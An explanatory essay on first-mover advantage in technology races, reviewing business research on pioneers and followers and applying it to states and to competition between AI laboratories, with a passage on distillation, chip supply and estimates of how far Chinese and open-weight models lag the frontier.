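# First-mover advantage in technology races, and how slow diffusion weakens it

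## What a first-mover advantage is and how technology spreads

A first-mover advantage is what a company, state or other actor gains from reaching a technology before its rivals. The term comes from business strategy and economics, but is now also applied to contests between states and to the development of artificial intelligence. Colour television in the United States is a simple case. In the early 1950s, the broadcaster CBS brought a colour system to the public before its rival RCA did. Black-and-white sets could not receive CBS's colour broadcasts, and CBS's colour system could not receive black-and-white programmes. Colour television took off only after RCA introduced a system that was compatible with black and white. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter, the business scholars Lieberman and Montgomery attribute the CBS system's failure largely to its incompatibility.

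CBS had a lead in the sense of a distance between the front-runner and a rival, whether or not that distance was worth anything. A lead can be measured as a gap in ideas or performance (a capability lead) or as a gap in months or years (a clock-time lead). When the pace of progress changes, the same capability lead corresponds to a different clock-time lead. If performance doubles every year, a front-runner whose system is twice as good as its rival's is a year ahead, but if performance doubles every three months, it is only three months ahead.

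A first-mover advantage is the benefit a company gets from being first, which is narrower than its overall success. Lieberman and Montgomery define it as a consequence of early entry into a new market, but it is hard to show how much of a company's success early entry caused. Samsung was repeatedly the first company to enter new generations of memory chips, and it earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had little competition. But it could enter first because it had already built strong technical skills at great expense, and it paid for each new generation with profits from the last. A company with those skills might have done well even without going first. Measuring the advantage therefore means comparing the company with itself in a world where it had not gone first. Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik proposed studying pioneers in this way in 2023, according to UCLA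 Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Nobody can observe that other world, so any estimate of the advantage depends on assumptions about it.

In a technology race, two or more actors work towards the same technology and each wants to get there first. A race can happen without a real first-mover advantage, because the actors only have to believe there is one. In the 1990s, companies and their investors rushed to be first into one internet market after another without much thought about what would protect their position once they were there.

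### Who was first?

Lieberman and Montgomery began studying first-mover advantage after discovering, over lunches at Stanford in the summer of 1986, that they meant different things by the term. Lieberman then asked colleagues at another university, whose answers varied even more. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) recounts this and repeats a worry from their original paper that the concept may be "too general and definitionally elusive to be useful" for empirical research. Their later chapter divides the problem into four questions: what, when, who and where.

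An actor can be first at different stages of a technology's development. The marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis distinguish the inventor, who first develops the technology, from the product pioneer, who first builds a working model, and the market pioneer, who first sells one. These are often three different parties, and the best-known company may be none of them. Microsoft, as UCLA Anderson Review points out, bought the operating system DOS, and Pampers was not the first disposable nappy. A country can also develop a technology without keeping its lead in the industry. Britain lost its lead in steel even though, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm observed in a passage quoted on The Victorian Web, every major innovation in steelmaking came from Britain or was developed there. These innovations included the Bessemer converter of 1856, which first made mass production possible.

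First-mover advantage can also refer to different kinds of benefit. A company can have the largest share of a market and make little money from it. Some founders want to build a firm that lasts, while others plan to sell theirs to a bigger company that enters the market later, so a pioneer that disappears can still have achieved what its founders wanted.

Whether a company benefits from being first depends on the period measured. It may do well out of being first over five years and badly over twenty, so opposing assessments can both be right. The answer also depends on how quickly competitors respond, because a pioneer that faces a rival after six months has different prospects from one that has no competitors for a decade.

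It can be hard to identify the first mover. Strictly, there can be only one, but several firms may enter a market at nearly the same time. When Lieberman tried to study internet companies, he got stuck on cases such as whether two firms that entered two days apart should both count as first.

Which firm counts as the first mover depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis class Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax. Lieberman and Montgomery reply that Thermofax copied onto coated paper, and that Xerox could just as well be called the pioneer of the plain-paper copier. Both sides have their facts right but define the market differently. The first mover can also differ by country. Gordon's held the pioneer's position in gin in Britain, while Beefeater was the first to establish a premium gin in the United States.

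An actor can be first to invent a technology, first to release a product, or first to bring the technology into wide use, so "first" means little unless one specifies which. CBS released a colour television product before RCA did, but RCA brought colour into wide use. People who disagree about whether being first is an advantage are sometimes using the word in different senses.

### Where an advantage comes from

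Lieberman and Montgomery recommend being suspicious whenever someone cites a first-mover advantage without naming a mechanism that could produce it in that case. Their 1988 survey, *First-Mover Advantages*, named three such mechanisms, and they added network effects ten years later.

A first mover can gain an advantage from technology it can keep private, through patents in some industries and secrecy in others. A chemical company can use a new process inside its own factory, whereas a company that invents a gadget has to sell copies to people who may take them apart. Experience also helps, because a producer that has made a product for longer usually makes it more cheaply, and a newcomer cannot simply buy that experience. This protection is weakest where the technology is improving rapidly, because rivals then have more chances to overtake the pioneer without copying anything.

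The first mover may also take something scarce, such as a mineral deposit or the only good site for a supermarket in a small town. It may also gain a place in buyers' minds, if they come to see the earliest brand as the authentic one and judge later brands against it. Skilled staff are scarce too, but they can resign, so Lieberman and Montgomery doubt that hiring the best people early gives lasting protection.

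Switching costs arise when a customer would lose money or have to spend extra effort by changing supplier. Airlines create them deliberately with frequent-flyer programmes, because a traveller who has collected miles with one airline gives something up by flying with another. Often switching costs arise without anyone planning them. An office that has trained its staff on one system and bought software for it will want a good reason to switch to another.

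A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Buyers and sellers attract each other to an auction site such as eBay, so a site that gathers both early is hard to displace. Network effects can also work against a pioneer. CBS was first with its colour television system, but the system was incompatible with the existing network of black-and-white sets and programmes, which mattered more. Being first with a platform that depends on network effects is also risky because it is hard to predict what users will want from a new platform and hard to change it once they are used to it.

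Lieberman and Montgomery observe that when customers prefer the first brand, have learned how to use it or depend on its network, the valuable asset lies with the customers rather than inside the pioneering firm. A patent protects an inventor who has sold nothing, but a pioneer must win customers before it gains an advantage of this kind, such as the loyalty created by a frequent-flyer programme.

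### What the first mover pays for

Each drawback of going first benefits later entrants, and the most direct benefit is free-riding. A pioneer often has to teach buyers what a new product is for and build the infrastructure around it, which later entrants then don't have to do. They also learn from the pioneer's research, because knowledge spreads when employees change jobs, scientists publish, engineers take apart a rival's product, and even when visitors tour a factory.

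Followers also benefit from entering after some of the early uncertainty has been resolved. In a new industry, nobody knows which technical approach will win or what customers will want. Firms try different designs until most of the market settles on one, which management scholars call the dominant design. A follower that enters around then skips the failed experiments, while the pioneer may have spent years gathering skills and equipment for a design nobody now wants. A latecomer can also bring better technology of its own, as Google did when it entered internet search several years after the pioneers.

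A first mover can also lose its advantage without being copied, when a new technology replaces the one it pioneered. The Digital Equipment Corporation was a highly successful pioneer of minicomputers, which were a step smaller than mainframes, but it failed when personal computers took over. Such substitutes are hard to foresee because the older technology is often still growing when the new one appears.

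Incumbent inertia makes such shifts more dangerous. A company with money sunk in one kind of plant has less reason than a newcomer to build another kind. It may hold back an improved product because it would reduce sales of the old one, or its organisation may have grown too rigid to change. Similarly, a city that has just paid for gas street lamps has less reason to install electric light than a town with no street lighting.

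Economists and historians had noticed this about whole countries long before business schools took it up. The American economist Thorstein Veblen offered an unusual explanation in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He argued that a technology grows up at home entangled with customs that have nothing to do with how it works, and that a community borrowing it from abroad takes the technique and mostly leaves the customs behind. In his imagined example, a settled farming people acquires cattle from nomadic herders without the herders' beliefs about them. Without its "fringe of conventional inhibitions and waste", the borrowed technique is more like a general principle than a fixed practice, so the borrowers can use it more freely and find new uses for it.

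In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that European countries that industrialised late did so differently because they were late, and that one difference was speed. He thought Marx was half right that the advanced country shows the less advanced one a picture of its own future. According to *Alexander Gerschenkron*, Fishlow's (2003) review essay on the book, the later a country started, the more it relied on advanced technology borrowed from abroad, and the more it needed some substitute for the capital and entrepreneurs it lacked. Large banks filled the gap in Germany, and the state did in Russia, which was further behind.

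So even on Gerschenkron's account, having technology to borrow was not enough, because the latecomer also had to build institutions capable of using it. Fishlow adds that many countries that started late never caught up, and that failures had no central place in the theory.

### Imitation and adoption

The spread of a technology is usually called "diffusion", which covers two processes that affect a lead in nearly opposite ways. Imitation is diffusion to rivals, who copy the technology, steal it, buy it, hire people who understand it or rediscover it themselves. Adoption is diffusion into use, when an economy, an army or an organisation puts an existing technology to work. RCA's introduction of its own colour system was imitation in this broad sense, and households' decisions about whether to buy a colour set were part of adoption.

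A front-runner's lead weakens if rivals copy its technology quickly, but also if users adopt it slowly, because the front-runner then has something few people are using yet. The claim that slow diffusion protects the leader may therefore be true if "diffusion" means copying by rivals but false if it means adoption by users.

| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow imitation** | The lead lasts and starts to pay early. This is the best case for a first mover. | The lead lasts, but the benefits come late. Rivals have time to copy the technology or find a substitute before it pays. |
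| **Fast imitation** | The lead is short but may pay well while it lasts. Switching costs or network effects can preserve some of the gain. | Rivals catch up before the technology is in wide use. The first mover may have paid for the invention and for teaching people to use it, with little in return. |

How much slow adoption harms a first mover depends on whether its rivals are competing for the same users. Suppose two companies sell to one set of customers, the follower needs two years to bring out a copy, and new buyers arrive at a steady rate. If the market takes four years to fill, the first seller has half of the buyers to itself before the copy appears. If it takes twenty years, the first seller has only a tenth of them to itself, and the rest can choose between the two products. Lieberman and Montgomery summarise the management writer Gary Hamel's advice for this situation, which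 is that following can be a good strategy if few customers are likely to buy for some time.

Suppose two countries use a technology in their own factories, the follower obtains it two years after the leader, and each then needs ten years to spread it through its economy. The leader reaches wide use in year ten and the follower in year twelve. Slow adoption delays the leader's gains, perhaps long enough for something better to come along, but it doesn't close the gap by itself. The follower must adopt faster than the leader to do that. If it needs only eight years, both countries reach wide use in year ten. Veblen saw this possibility in borrowing technology, and this is also the case in which a leader's inertia would hurt it most.

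In business research, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla use a similar two-by-two scheme, which sorts markets by how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. They think a pioneer can gain a lasting advantage where the technology changes slowly. If the market also grows slowly, as it did for Scotch tape, the pioneer needs some mechanism that protects its position. If the market grows fast, as it did early on for sewing machines, the pioneer also needs the resources to serve new groups of customers as they appear. They expect the pioneer to gain little where the technology changes quickly but the market grows slowly, as with digital cameras. Their technology axis tracks how soon a better product will displace the pioneer's rather than how soon rivals can copy it, and a pioneer can be displaced even if it keeps its technology secret.

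An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, however long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to permit complete world domination. Researchers disagree about whether a lead of months could become one. In a very fast takeoff, a lead of a few weeks can mean a wide gap in capability, but the leader must still put that capability to use.

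## What studies of firms found about being first

Whether companies seem to gain from being first depends heavily on what researchers measure. Most studies use market share because it is the easiest to measure. In 1997, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed 66 tests of first-mover advantage and found that 54 supported it (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016, *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*). But they also found that tests using market share were far more likely to show an advantage than tests using profit or other outcomes, according to UCLA Anderson Review. When they excluded market share and several study design features they questioned, they found no evidence of an advantage.

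In most of this research, the first mover is the first company to sell a product, whether or not it invented it.

### Market share and profit

Money market funds put savers' money into short-term debt, and a rival can easily set up a similar fund. In 1998 Richard Makadok found that first movers in this market had an average share of 29.2%, against 19.2% for second movers and 5.7% for third movers. Later entrants had even smaller shares. Lieberman and Montgomery cite these figures as evidence that a pioneer can keep a larger share for some time even where entry is easy.

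However, a pioneer starts with the whole market, so its larger share some years later may just be what remains of that initial share. Lieberman and Montgomery add that price and advertising generally affect a company's results more than its order of entry does, which gives a late entrant with enough money a chance to catch up.

The evidence on profit is thinner and less favourable to pioneers. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneers in consumer and industrial goods were more profitable than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years, and less profitable after that. Customers favoured the pioneers, as earlier studies had found, but the pioneers' higher costs eventually outweighed this. Patents, a strong market position and consumers who learned little could together keep a pioneer ahead. Their follow-up, *Disentangling Pioneering Cost Advantages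 and Disadvantages* (2008), split costs into purchasing, production and selling to find the sources of pioneers' cost advantages and disadvantages.

First movers do not always do well in their early years. This matters to a company that cares most about the next decade and might still choose to go first after looking at the 12 to 14 years. Lieberman and Montgomery summarise a 1998 study by Luo and Peng of 96 foreign-invested enterprises in China. Earlier entrants had higher returns on sales and equity, but in a separate test covering the first three years of operations, they earned only a little over half the return on investment of late entrants.

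### Survival

Much of the evidence on market share, and Boulding and Christen's evidence on profit, comes from the PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy) database, for which companies described their own businesses. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that PIMS left out companies that had failed and let the survivors decide whether they had been pioneers. About 52% of the businesses in the database called themselves pioneers, including several that competed in the same product category.

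Golder and Tellis instead searched old articles and books, preferring those written while each market was developing. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Given that description without the name, a reader today would probably think of McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis identified the first seller in each of 36 product categories and counted it as a failure if sales under its original brand name had ended. 47% of pioneers failed by that measure, and only 11% still led their markets. They then looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. Only 8% of these failed, and on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis think the early leaders did well because they saw an opportunity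 and committed large resources to it.

The gap between 47% and 8% does not show that entering later is safer, because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already won the largest share of the market. A company that entered second and soon collapsed is left out. A fair test would compare all pioneers with all followers. The study does show that pioneers often fail and that the eventual leader is usually another company. Golder and Tellis did not get this result by choosing categories where pioneers had done badly. They deliberately included seven categories with famous pioneers, and two of those seven pioneers also failed.

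Lieberman and Montgomery regard Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, so their objection is about how broadly to define a category. Golder and Tellis quote a 1959 *Business Week* article that said Xerox, then called Haloid, was entering a field that already had some 30 manufacturers. They argue that if researchers may narrow a category at will, they can call the leader of every subcategory its pioneer, and no evidence could count against the theory. But if a category is very broad, an earlier product that did the job badly can get the credit for an important innovation. Reclassifying Xerox would change one category in 36, and so would move the failure rate by at most three percentage points. The same objection could be raised against other entries, though, such as cameras, where the list has the daguerreotype of 1839 as the pioneer and Kodak, which entered in 1888, as a follower.

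Other studies of survival disagree with Golder and Tellis and with one another. A 1995 review by Kalyanaram and colleagues, which Lieberman and Montgomery cite, concluded that order of entry had no relation to long-term survival, while some later studies found that pioneers survived longer in markets with strong network effects. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success, and Golder and Tellis acknowledge that some of the failed pioneers they studied may have earned a good return.

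### How soon competitors arrive

A first mover has the market to itself until somebody else enters, and that period has become much shorter. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured this period for 46 major innovations in the United States, from commercial introduction to the start of competitors' entry. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the decline mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage. Growing markets also attracted entrants.

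A pioneer can keep its advantage after competitors arrive. Golder and Tellis's study included 16 product categories that began after the Second World War. In those categories, the pioneer typically led for five years, and the average was 12 years because a few pioneers led for much longer. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2003 study in which followers entered newer product categories faster but did not completely overcome the pioneer's advantage.

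### When customers cannot yet use the product

A pioneer may have no competitors for years and still gain little if its customers are waiting for something else they need to use the product. Adner and Kapoor (2008), in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, studied this problem in semiconductor lithography, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Their data covered 33 companies and nine generations of lithography tools between 1962 and 2005.

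They distinguished components, which the toolmaker builds into its machine, from complements, which the chipmaker has to combine with the machine. The main components were the lens and the energy source. The complements were the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the resist, a coating on the wafer that reacts to the light. When the industry moved to light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, toolmakers needed fused silica lenses, and lasers in place of mercury lamps. But chipmakers could not use these tools effectively until they also had a new mask material and a new kind of resist.

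Adner and Kapoor measured how hard each part was to develop by counting articles about its technical problems in a leading industry journal. They found that early entrants generally had larger market shares than late entrants, and that this advantage was greatest when the components were difficult. They argue that solving hard problems with suppliers taught the leader more and made its work harder to copy. When the complements were difficult and the components were not, the leader did slightly worse than later entrants. Lieberman and Montgomery go further and describe early entry in such cases as unsuccessful.

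Adner and Kapoor argue that slow adoption hurt the leader in two ways. Rivals had more time to catch up before sales took off, and the leader made fewer tools in the meantime, so it gained less experience even if nobody copied it. In *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem*, from the Tuck School of Business, Adner compares the early mover to someone who reaches the starting line first, which does not predict who will finish first.

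The study's main weakness is that it covers one industry and nine generations. Each generation has a single score for the difficulty of its complements, so some other difference between generations could explain part of the result. The finding still held when Adner and Kapoor left out two generations, X-ray and electron-beam lithography, that never dominated the market.

### Fast and slow markets

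Slow growth can also help a pioneer. In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) explain this by how market growth and technical change affect the mechanisms that protect a pioneer.

When a market grows slowly, the pioneer has time to organise its production and can serve a large share of customers. Buyers also get used to its product, which makes switching harder. In a fast-growing market, there are more new buyers than the pioneer can serve, so followers can grow without taking anyone's customers. If the number of customers doubles in a year and nobody leaves, half the customers at the end of it are new and have no supplier to switch from.

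Slow technical change helps the pioneer because its experience remains useful and it can match small improvements by rivals. A sudden change can make that experience obsolete, and a follower can start with the new technology. The pioneer is in the worst position when the market and the technology both change quickly, because it has to expand while replacing its product.

Gomez and colleagues studied 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2008, when the market grew rapidly and the industry moved from second- to third-generation networks. The arrival of the new networks reduced the pioneers' advantage in both market share and profit, while rapid market growth reduced only their advantage in market share. In 1999, the pioneers' average profit margin, before interest, tax and depreciation, was 33 percentage points higher than the followers', but by 2008 the gap was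 11 points. It narrowed because the followers became much more profitable, while the pioneers' margins hardly changed.

The evidence on market growth conflicts, however. Lieberman and Montgomery describe two studies, one of 4,480 firms in China, in which pioneers gained more market share in fast-growing industries. The Chinese study found no such effect on profit. The result for technical change supports the theory better, since Gomez and colleagues found it for both market share and profit.

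Political stability also seems to help pioneers. Magnusson, Westjohn and colleagues found in *Environmental Dynamics and First-Mover Advantages in Emerging Markets* (2012) that advertising agencies that entered emerging markets early outperformed later ones, and that early entry was more likely to bring a lasting advantage in politically stable countries. They give the example of Pepsi, which made an agreement with the Soviet government in 1972 and had a head start of about twenty years on Coca-Cola. After the communist government fell, Pepsi lost its preferred status and Coca-Cola soon overtook it.

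Suarez and Lanzolla's argument implies that slow diffusion does not always hurt the leader. In a slow market like the one for Scotch tape, the product already works for the people who buy it, but there are few new buyers each year. The pioneer can serve most of them and gain experience. The lithography toolmakers' market was slow for a different reason, which was that customers could not make full use of the product until other companies had finished their work. The toolmakers gained few customers and little experience while they waited. A pioneer whose product already works still needs something to keep rivals out.

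### Missing failures and able pioneers

Failed pioneers are often missing from the data, which makes going first look better than it is. Golder and Tellis found that pioneers had an average market share of 10% when failures were counted as zero, and 19% when only survivors were counted. Studies using PIMS data had put it at about 30%. Golder and Tellis think the gap between 19% and 30% probably arises because some companies were wrongly listed as pioneers, since a successful company may come to be remembered as the first.

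Historical research doesn't fully solve this problem. A company may have sold a product before anyone on Golder and Tellis's list and disappeared without a record, in which case the true failure rate is higher than 47%. Golder and Tellis also chose only well-established product categories, so their sample leaves out pioneers of products that never caught on. Lieberman still considers the problem of failed pioneers unresolved, and told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

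Managers have nevertheless made expensive decisions because they believed in first-mover advantage. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007), a paper on why the idea has been so successful, quotes Boulding and Christen's observation that managers used it to justify entering emerging markets such as China.

The other main weakness of this research is that companies choose when to enter. If the most capable companies tend to go first, as Samsung did in memory chips, a simple comparison with followers will exaggerate the benefit of being early. Research that Gomez and colleagues cite found that only technologically strong pioneers benefited from entering early. But a comparison could also understate the benefit. Lieberman thinks a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within one, while a very large company can wait and enter quickly once the market exists. If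 so, pioneers will often be weaker than the followers they face.

Researchers can try to correct for this statistically, as Boulding and Christen did, but the best solution would be to assign the order of entry at random. Washington State came close when it used a lottery for cannabis retailers. The dissertation *Three Essays on Entry Timing* uses that lottery to compare early and late entrants without the usual worry that more capable firms chose to enter first. It found that pioneers were more likely to have an advantage where rivalry was more intense. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than an ordinary comparison, but running a local shop has little to do with developing a new technology.

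### What carries over to states and AI laboratories

We can learn little about states from the averages in these studies, because a market share of 29% has no military equivalent and a state does not usually disappear when one of its technology programmes fails. But the mechanisms apply more widely. A country that builds a new aircraft before it has trained crews or suitable bases has much the same problem as a toolmaker whose customers are waiting for a resist.

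Studying only the survivors, which exaggerates the advantages of being first among firms, can also distort comparisons of countries. Many latecomers to industry never caught up, so anyone who looks only at successes such as Germany will overestimate the advantages of starting late.

AI laboratories are more like the companies in these studies when they sell products to customers who could buy from a rival. Suarez and Lanzolla's theory suggests that the first laboratory to release such a product will struggle to keep an advantage while the technology is changing quickly, unless something like network effects protects it. The selection problem applies too, since a laboratory may be ahead because it has better researchers or more computing power. Its success is therefore weak evidence that being first helped.

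The studies are much less informative about a leader that can use its technology to extend its lead. An AI system can help develop its successor, unlike a safety razor or condensed milk. The studies also don't show whether a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, because the companies were competing for customers and profits and had no prospect of dominating the world.

The timescales in these studies also differ greatly from those in AI. Golder and Tellis's early leaders entered an average of five years after the pioneer, even in the markets that began after the Second World War. Gomez and colleagues counted two mobile operators as joint first movers if they entered within six months of each other. By that rule, two AI laboratories that released similar systems three months apart would both count as first movers.

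## How rivals catch up by imitation

Although knowledge moves between companies more easily than it once did, a follower rarely gets the pioneer's complete design. It picks up some of what the pioneer learned and works out the rest itself, so how long the pioneer's lead lasts depends partly on how much of the original work the follower can skip.

### What a follower saves

A follower knows that the technology works, while the first company to attempt it has to spend money without knowing whether it is possible. After August 1945, for example, every government knew that an atomic bomb could be built. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek still had to find a method, but it knew from o1 that one existed, and it released a comparable model in January 2025.

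A follower can also avoid dead ends. If a pioneer built five prototypes and four failed, a rival that learns which one succeeded only has to build that one.

The economist Edwin Mansfield tried to measure these savings in the 1980s. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, he found that copying a patented innovation cost about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. He also found, by their account, that imitators had copied 60% of patented innovations within four years of their introduction. He later found that the details of new products and processes tended to leak within about a year.

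So copying was quick but expensive. If a product cost the pioneer £100 million to develop, a follower would spend about £65 million to copy it, and the pioneer would need to earn £35 million while alone in the market to offset the difference. Rivals also took much longer to produce a copy than to learn the details, and after four years they had not copied 40% of the innovations, though some of those may not have been worth copying.

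Experience did not reliably keep followers out either. Lieberman studied 39 chemical processing industries in which producers' costs fell substantially as they gained experience. Late entrants still got in because the process technology had spread.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. They compare Germany before the First World War with China today. Britain made older battleships obsolete when it launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, but Germany was building comparable ships within a few years. By 2019, China had spent decades trying to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, with help from espionage, and they judged that it had still not succeeded.

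According to Gilli and Gilli, modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts and millions of lines of code, and a change to one part can cause trouble in another. Engineers learn to solve such problems by working on the aircraft, and much of what they learn is never written down. A country that steals the drawings still lacks this tacit knowledge, as well as the laboratories, factories and suppliers the original builder had. Gilli and Gilli argue against the view, associated with Gerschenkron, that a latecomer can catch up quickly by borrowing.

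Two cases cannot establish a trend, and military secrecy makes it hard to know how good the Chinese aircraft is. The argument is also compatible with Mansfield's figures, because many of his imitators were probably companies that already knew how to make similar products. A country building its first stealth fighter has to acquire most of the skills as well as the design.

A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can make a perfect copy, which is not true of a jet engine. But developing the next model takes chips, electricity, data centres and experienced staff, which a rival does not get by copying the file.

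### How AI knowledge spreads

Followers have got some of the most important ideas free from published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. A laboratory can hoard its own discoveries while still reading everyone else's papers.

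Staff moves are harder to stop, and they are the main way tacit skill spreads. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) cites a finding that 33% of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from revealing particular secrets, but not from using their general expertise. Abiri adds that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. These researchers might carry knowledge to China, but many of them work in the United States and stay there.

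Some developers give rivals the finished model. A developer that releases an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run or modify the model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, three of the leading Chinese laboratories, have all done this. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can reach them only through the developer's own service. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that a company would therefore struggle to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving its models or compete on other services.

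Downloading a model does not usually give a rival the data or the full method behind it. The rival can get some of what is missing through distillation, which means putting questions to a more capable model and training its own model on the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot in 2026 of distilling an Anthropic model.

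The leader can make distillation harder. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. This is one person's account of one delay, but if it is right, Z.AI depended on its rivals' models to keep to its schedule. A developer that relies on distillation also can't start learning from a leader's model until the leader gives customers access to it.

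Theft can give a follower a model the leader never meant to share. Abiri mentions two security failures in 2023, a leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA model and a breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development. Other developers soon built a range of models on LLaMA. Stolen weights are as good as the original on the day of the theft, but the thief needs chips to run them and skilled staff to improve them.

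A follower that waits can match the leader's earlier results for less money. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $13 today would cost $1 in a year and about 8 cents in two. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to as much as a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

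Those figures are for using a model, but the cost of training one has fallen too. Abiri reports that matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. He also reports that DeepSeek spent about $6 million training the model that rivalled o1, while its American competitors spent roughly $100 million. He acknowledges that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher, since the $6 million leaves out much of the spending before the final training run.

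Falling costs benefit the leader as well as its followers, so they do not close the gap by themselves. A better training method that lets a follower reach last year's standard on a small budget may let the leader go further on a large one.

### What is hard to copy

Chips are the clearest example of a technology that a follower can read how to design and still be unable to make in quantity. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Combining these estimates, Nvidia's total computing power produced would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and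 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The gap also appears in data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and an estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI calculated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

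Software makes switching to Chinese chips harder still. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for these chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy. It forecasts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep training their models on Western chips whenever they can get them.

A company that cannot make or import the best chips can rent them, and Chinese laboratories have done so through data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for such arrangements when they would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could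 also delay Z.AI's flagship into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap with competitors could be up to nine months.

Doubling the interval between releases less than doubles the average lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches what the leaders had six months earlier. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows from six months to twelve between releases and averages nine. If it releases one a year, the lag grows from six months to eighteen and averages twelve. The slower schedule therefore adds three months to the average, and more if each new model is also weaker than it would have been. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and the rule was a week old when the report appeared, so nobody yet knows how large the effect will be.

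### How far behind are the followers?

Most estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to find an older model that performed about as well as the follower's new one.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The open-weight lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the data, and counted the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch AI has also used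 the index to compare Chinese and American models since 2023.

CAISI (2026) compares Chinese and American models by finding the American model with about the same ability as a Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. To estimate ability, it tests models on hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that the chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

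AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

| Source | Models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
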